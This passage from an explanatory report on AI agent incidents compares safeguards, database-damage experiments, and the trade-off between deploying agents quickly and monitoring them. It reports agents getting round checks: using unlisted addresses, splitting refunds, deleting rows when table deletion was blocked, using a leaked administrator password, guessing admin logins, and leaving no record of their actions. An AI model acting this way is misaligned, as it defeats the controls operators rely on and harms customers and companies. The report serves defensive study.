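| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
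| Checks in the tools, such as spending limits and lists of permitted actions | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

Each safeguard ran on different replications, so small differences between the rows mean little. Checks in the tools worked well until the same harmful action took another form. One check blocked web addresses on a website's list of forbidden pages, but GPT-5.6-luna fetched the same data every time from an address missing from the list. A £50 limit on single refunds would also miss a wrong £80 refund if the agent split it into two smaller ones.

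Confirmation prevented all harm partly because the simulated user never tired and approved only actions requested in the task. But real users of Claude Code approve nearly all permission prompts. Amy Clarke would probably approve the prompt "Refund £38 on order 50417?" because the customer wanted a refund.

Confirmation can also keep agents from finishing tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, though on a different set of tasks, so the effect on task completion is uncertain.

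Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. The shop could limit its refund tool to order numbers from the complaining customer's own account. The tool would then reject 50417, which came from James Martin's account, however sensible the model's explanation sounded. This works without anyone watching, but developers have to decide beforehand which data may go where.

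### What decides the damage in a database

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked whether the damage depends most on the model, its permissions, the database software or the backups. They develop a database tool themselves, and registered their plan publicly before the main trials.

In one part of the study, a script made 22 mistakes, such as deleting a table or overwriting every row, in each of four common databases where the mistake was possible. Without backups, 17 of the 21 mistakes possible in PostgreSQL permanently destroyed protected rows, and the other three databases did no better. With the minimum backup that each supplier recommends, the researchers recovered all protected rows in all four databases. These conditions were ideal, because the researchers had made the backup just before each mistake. PocketOS had only a three-month-old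 backup of its own.

In the other part, small language models worked on realistic tasks in nine database systems. With full access, the share of trials in which they permanently destroyed protected rows ranged from 0 of 432 on Cassandra to 67 of 432 (15.5%) on SQLite. The rates for the four main models ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders. Often the task had told the agent to remove everything not on a list that omitted the backup.

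Agents also made destructive mistakes on Cassandra, but Cassandra automatically saves a copy of a table before deleting or emptying it. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes by default. The researchers tried to restore the data within seconds, but a company that noticed the deletion an hour later would not be able to undo it. Fast detection therefore matters when an action can be undone only for a limited time.

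Limiting the agents' permissions helped only where the limits covered the action that caused the loss. This table counts trials in which agents destroyed original records and excludes those in which they destroyed only the backup copy.

| Database | Full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Kafka | 14 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| MySQL | 31 of 432 | 29 of 432 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 of 432 | 21 of 432 |

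On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the limits blocked those. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, the suppliers' recommended limits stop an agent from deleting a table but still let it delete rows. Some agents that weren't allowed to empty a table deleted its rows instead. The shop has a similar problem, because an agent that must be able to pay refunds can pay one to the wrong person.

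Some agents also looked for ways around the limits. In 106 trials, an agent with limited access found an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table, and it used the password in 24 of those trials. In one task, agents tried to log in under guessed administrator names in 127 of 288 trials, and the database refused every attempt. Such attempts would be a good trigger for an alert, because a refund agent has no reason to log in as an administrator.

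In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing one. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the database before and after rather than rely on the agent's report. Their models were small enough to run on one laptop, so the loss rates may not apply to the larger models that most companies use. The results on backups are more general, because a script made those mistakes without any model.

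### What offline rebuilds leave out

A replication starts from a public report rather than the company's logs. Wang, Alam and colleagues note that reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool result that came just before the harm, all of which a good trace contains. Of the 51 replications that caused no harm at first, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records, its versions agreed with the originals on only six.

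The rebuilds also leave out the staff who would receive an alert, decide whether it is serious and look for someone with the authority to stop the agent. At OpenAI, responders traced suspicious activity to the right source on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. A rebuild of the agents' behaviour can't reproduce that decision or the pressures behind it.

Recovery is mostly missing too. ROGUE-AI's code checks for harm when a session ends, so a database that staff could restore in minutes counts the same as one that would take days. Kaya and colleagues do include recovery, but a script carries it out immediately and no customers are waiting.

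As a result, these experiments provide evidence on warnings, approvals, permissions and backups, but hardly any on monitoring by people. Researchers could test it by giving an agent a simulated day of refunds to process and alerting a responder after one minute, one hour or eight hours. They could then compare how much money went to the wrong customers before the responder stopped the agent, and how much of it the shop could recover.

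## Why deploying faster than governing can lead to incidents

In the ROGUE-AI rebuilds, removing a single hazard nearly always removed the harm. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on deployment speed, in which some companies deploy agents before their controls are ready and others have to wait. The argument that fast deployment causes incidents therefore depends on plausible mechanisms, some well documented, and on comparisons between companies, which are much weaker evidence.

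### More agents than reviewers can cover

A developer can copy an existing agent in an afternoon, but a company may need months to hire and train someone to review its work. Suppose a company starts with 100 agents and can monitor all of them. Every six months, the number of agents doubles, while the number it can monitor grows by 50.

| Month | Agents | Agents it can monitor | Coverage | Unmonitored agents |
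|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 50 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 200 |
| 18 | 800 | 250 | 31% | 550 |

The monitoring team has more than doubled its capacity in 18 months and could truthfully report steady progress.

The result depends heavily on how fast the number of agents grows. Gravitee's averages of 37 and 84 agents per firm, about six months apart, imply even faster growth, though a few firms could account for most of it. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives, who expected only 38% more agents by 2027. If the invented company had 38% more agents after a year, it would have 138 and could monitor 200. However, 70% of the executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track, so their forecasts may be based on an incomplete count.

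Coverage figures also give every agent equal weight. A company that can monitor only 250 of its 800 agents should choose those that make payments or change data. Leaving the ones that summarise meetings unmonitored may add little risk. To choose, the company needs an inventory of its agents and what each can access.

### Access granted before anyone sets limits

Giving an agent broad access is often the quickest way to get it working, because an agent with narrow permissions fails whenever it needs something its developer didn't foresee. The developer may plan to narrow the access later, but has little pressure to do so once the agent works.

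The token that the agent used to delete PocketOS's database shows how this can happen without anyone choosing to take a risk. Crane complained that Railway's customers couldn't restrict a token to one environment. Railway said they could, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the options obvious, and "the path of least resistance" led to one that worked for the whole account. Either way, a customer in a hurry was likely to end up with too much access.

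Teleport (2026), which sells access-control software, commissioned a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would have, and 67% relied on static credentials, such as passwords or keys that stay valid until someone changes them. An agent that finds such a key in an old file can use it months after the job it was created for has ended.

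### Alerts that reach nobody with authority

A company that launches agents before assigning owners may send alerts to a shared mailbox or to a developer who has changed jobs. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible for AI. Another 28% named the board or executives, and 18% named the chief information or technology officer. These leaders may be the right people to answer to a regulator, but they are unlikely to be watching for refund alerts after hours.

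Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers in IBM's survey said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

Ownership becomes harder to assign when agents direct other agents. *When Agents Manage Agents, Blame Disappears. Consequences Don't* (Moses, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent cuts costs by shutting down a group of servers, one of which runs a bank's fraud checks. The agent acts on an analysis by a second agent, which used a badly configured memory store run by a third. The agent that monitors them uses the same memory store, so it raises no alert. Nobody is responsible for the combined result, although each part has an owner. Moses is the chief executive of Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The design risk is still real,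 because a monitor can fail along with the agent it watches if both depend on the same data.

### Mistakes that repeat because nobody learns of them

Slow detection lets errors accumulate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 agents each take 200 actions a day and one action in 10,000 is harmful.

- 40 × 200 = 8,000 actions a day
- 8,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.8 harmful actions a day
- With a detection time of one day, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, or about one undiscovered harmful action at any time
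- With a detection time of 60 days, 0.8 × 60 = 48 undiscovered harmful actions

Sixty days is how long the slowest-to-detect failure in Wu's study lasted.

If the errors are unrelated, the agents cause about 292 harmful actions a year whether detection takes a day or 60 days. Faster detection lets the company repair each error sooner, but it doesn't make the next one less likely. If all the errors come from one fault, such as a search that confuses customers with the same name, the company can fix the fault as soon as it notices the first case. The fault then causes about one wrong refund if the company detects it after a day, and about 48 if it takes 60 days. Monitoring therefore prevents the most harm when errors share a cause and somebody corrects it.

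Many companies seem to rely on their customers to tell them about faults in their agents. In a Monte Carlo survey described in *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them* (Sekuj, 2026), 52% of agent builders learned of faults from customer complaints. But a customer who gains from an error, as James Martin did, may never report it.

Companies can also repeat each other's mistakes. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said companies had little incentive to report incidents, and that some had reason to hide information useful to others. A prominent warning after the first deletion at Railway in April might have protected PocketOS.

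### Rewards for launching

A manager who launches an agent can point to the hours it saves within weeks. If a colleague's review prevents an incident, nobody sees the incident, and the colleague may get the blame for the delay. The harm from skipping the review may also fall on the company's customers instead of the company. When PocketOS lost its database, car-rental firms had to deal with customers whose bookings had disappeared.

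Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned competitive pressure and a "move fast and break things" mindset, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), technology leaders reported that 52% of AI initiatives run by individual departments lacked formal approval or oversight. Similarly, 47% of large US companies in another EY survey had bypassed governance to meet a deadline.

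In Monte Carlo's survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation had deployed agents faster than their teams felt prepared to support, as did 75% of software developers and engineers. Leaders were more likely than builders to say that their organisation had documented criteria for when an agent is ready (58% against 46%), so those who set launch dates may be relying on criteria that the builders have never seen.

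Managers who launch agents early aren't necessarily acting unreasonably. Even an unprepared team may launch an agent that does more good than harm, especially if the agent can only read data. The incentive to launch early is harmful when the person who gains from it doesn't have to consider the losses it may cause.

### What a survey of 260 practitioners can show

Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026) is the original report of that survey, which covers 260 engineers, architects and leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sekuj compares builders at organisations where only the engineering team is accountable for an agent's failures with builders at organisations where engineering and leadership explicitly share accountability.

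| Builders who | Engineering alone | Shared with leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to rebuild deployed systems significantly | 70% | 22% |
| Have discovered unauthorised access by an agent | 63% | 39% |

Shared accountability could help, because an engineer who wants to delay a launch is more likely to succeed if a senior manager will also answer for the result. But the survey is weak evidence that it helps.

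Sekuj gives the same figures, 70% and 63%, for builders whose organisations deployed agents faster than their teams were ready. The two groups may be largely the same people, or someone may have copied the figures into the wrong place. Sekuj also doesn't give the size of either accountability group. If each had 50 people, the difference in unauthorised access would be just large enough that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, but if each had 25, chance could easily explain it.

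Neither outcome in the table is an incident. A team may rebuild a system because it has found a better design, and an agent may read a file it shouldn't without harming anyone. Sekuj also describes the access as "unauthorized" in one place and as unknown to the builders in another. These are different problems, because an agent could have permission to use a system without its builders realising.

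Organisations with shared accountability also deployed more slowly, according to Sekuj. Careful managers may choose both shared accountability and slower deployment, and may also hire better engineers and buy better tools. The survey can't separate these causes. Sekuj concludes that companies should invest in better visibility, and Monte Carlo has an interest in that conclusion.

### Why comparisons between companies mislead

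Companies that look for incidents find more of them. Suppose one company monitors its agents closely, another barely does, and monitoring halves the harm.

| | Little monitoring | Close monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in a year | 10 | 5 |
| Share the company notices | 20% | 80% |
| Incidents it reports | 2 | 4 |

The safer company reports twice as many incidents. A survey of these two would suggest that monitoring doubles the risk.

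IBM found that incident risk rises with AI adoption at organisations that govern AI manually, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. This is consistent with reviewers falling behind, but organisations that use more agents would also have more incidents even if each agent stayed as safe as before.

ITPro also reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents. CIO Dive (2026) reports that organisations with built-in governance and financial controls deployed 16 times more agents. If these are the same organisations and they had about 16 times as many agents as the rest, they had roughly one twenty-first as many incidents per agent (0.75 ÷ 16). Controls alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Some organisations may count every small script as an agent, which would raise the number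 of agents without adding much risk.

IBM's comparison is also limited by its method. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) explains that the analysis grouped survey respondents and modelled their answers. The analysis did not assign controls to some companies and withhold them from others.

Causation can also be reversed, because an incident often prompts a company to start monitoring. A company surveyed a month later will report both. An incident may also lead executives to share accountability, which would make Monte Carlo's comparison understate any benefit of sharing. If they blame the engineers instead, the comparison would overstate the benefit.

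The same problems affect the evidence that monitoring saves money. EY's *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) reports that respondents with real-time monitoring were 65% more likely to see improved cost savings. Monitoring may save money by catching errors early, but profitable, well-run companies can also afford more of it.

A company with several hundred similar agents could run a much better test of monitoring by closely monitoring a random half of them for three months and leaving the rest with ordinary checks. It should measure harm the same way in both halves, for example by auditing a random sample of payments, so that it doesn't count more incidents in the closely monitored half just because it looked harder there.

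### The case for limits over watching

Critics of the emphasis on monitoring argue that companies should mainly restrict what agents can do. Narrow permissions, separate credentials, delayed deletion and backups work even when nobody is watching. They matter most when an agent can do damage in seconds, as in the PocketOS deletion.

A simple formula shows when this argument is strongest:

H = r × (a + bT)

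H is the average cost of harm from one day's actions, and r is the number of harmful actions per day. Each harmful action has an immediate cost of a, plus b for each day until someone notices it, and T is the detection time in days. Permissions mainly reduce r, delayed deletion and backups mainly reduce a, and monitoring reduces T.

The next table uses invented costs and the rate of 0.8 harmful actions a day from the earlier illustration. Each action causes an immediate loss of £100 in one case and £10,000 in the other, plus £10 for every day it goes unnoticed.

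| | £100 lost at once | £10,000 lost at once |
|---|---|---|
| Detection after 60 days | £560 a day | £8,480 a day |
| Detection after one day | £88 a day | £8,008 a day |
| Half as many harmful actions, detection after 60 days | £280 a day | £4,240 a day |

Faster detection prevents most of the damage when it builds up slowly, but hardly helps when nearly all of it is immediate. In that case, halving the number of harmful actions helps far more.

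Teleport's survey seems to offer strong evidence for restricting AI systems' access. Of the organisations whose AI systems had excessive access, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access each task required. These figures count organisations that had an incident, not the number of incidents, so they don't support Teleport's description of 4.5 times more incidents. They also include incidents that respondents strongly suspected but had not confirmed. If the two groups make up the whole sample, the overall rate of 59% implies that the group with limited access had about 60 members. Even with a group that small, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

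Reverse causation could explain part of the link between broad access and incidents, since a security chief may recognise that an agent has too much access only after a leak. Organisations that grant little access may also have fewer incidents because they use AI less. Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* reports that 72% of organisations confident in their AI deployments had incidents, compared with 33% of the others, perhaps because the confident ones used AI more.

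Controlled experiments provide better evidence. In one ROGUE-AI rebuild, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Wang and colleagues saw harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the software identified the tool by name, but in none of 16 when it checked a fingerprint of the tool's description before each call. The check worked without sending an alert for a person to read.

Many practitioners also favour restriction. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and other organisations told NIST about securing agents. They most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and controls that act while the agent runs. They considered monitoring essential but immature. This is some evidence that experts agree, though MeriTalk reports that NIST's request mentioned least privilege and rollback, which may have encouraged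 those answers. Several respondents also sell security products.

### What limits can't do without monitoring

Limits stop only the kinds of action that someone thought to restrict. The shop can add a rule that compares the two accounts in a refund, but it has to find out about the error first.

Safeguards for undoing an action also depend on someone noticing in time. Railway's new 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS's database, but it would not help a company that takes 60 days to discover that an agent deleted an archive nobody opens. A company should therefore choose the delay and the detection time together, so that someone checks deletions well before they become permanent.

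Monitoring also shows which permissions are too broad. Suppose the shop's payment login lets the refund agent pay refunds, change customers' bank details and export transaction lists. If three months of records show that the agent has only ever paid refunds, the shop can remove the other two permissions with little risk to its service. The records can also show that a limit is too tight, for example if staff approve every refund between £50 and £70 without finding a problem.

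Some companies can start restricting access without detailed records. A coding agent in a test environment shouldn't be able to delete live data, and a company can remove that ability today. Limits should come before monitoring for actions that cause immediate and permanent damage. Monitoring is more valuable for actions an agent must be free to take and for harm that builds up gradually.

### What earlier technologies suggest

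Businesses have often adopted technology before they could control it. Long before AI agents, employees brought in software and online services without approval, a practice known as shadow IT. An executive quoted in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) described unapproved AI as the same problem at ten times the scale. The comparison suggests that a ban alone won't work, though "ten times" is one person's impression.

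FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that adopting networked computers taught the US government hard lessons about controlling access and tracing actions to whoever took them. Rao and colleagues note that by 2008 developers were converging on shared methods for checking software throughout its life, which they later adapted to machine learning.

These precedents make it plausible that governance of agents will catch up. But they are only analogies, and unlike most earlier software, agents can find and use access that nobody meant to give them. The precedents also don't show how many incidents happened before governance caught up, or how many a slower rollout would have prevented.

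### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment has drawbacks too. A customer may wait days for a refund that an agent could pay in seconds, and employees may keep doing dull work that an agent could do well. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, writes that many organisations cite the lack of reliable security standards as a reason to delay or abandon agents. It argues that US government agencies lose especially valuable uses this way, but doesn't quantify the loss.

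Slow reviews can also make oversight worse. Markovic describes a study by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, based on interviews with 154 executives. Some of their organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment waits a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the company ends up with unregistered agents. AWS may be biased, because it earns money when companies run more AI on its servers, but Okta's employees gave a similar reason for using unapproved tools.

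The value of a delay depends on what the company does with the time. Suppose the refund agent saves the shop £1,000 a day, and its mistakes cost £560 a day without monitoring and £88 with it. If the shop launches at once, it gains £440 a day. If it waits 30 days to set up monitoring, it gives up £13,200 but then gains £912 a day, so it catches up 28 days after the later launch. If the monitoring is never finished, or doesn't shorten the detection time, the delay only loses money. If each mistake immediately lost the shop £10,000, the agent would cost more than it saves even with monitoring, and the shop shouldn't let it pay refunds until it has reduced that risk.

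A company can often launch an agent in stages instead of launching it fully at once or delaying it for a long time. Like the Singapore Consensus, the AWS study recommends giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, and it adds that companies should keep the option to reduce that freedom again. In the shop, the agent could start by drafting refunds for a clerk to send. After a few weeks of accurate drafts, it could pay small refunds itself, but only to the account that made the complaint.
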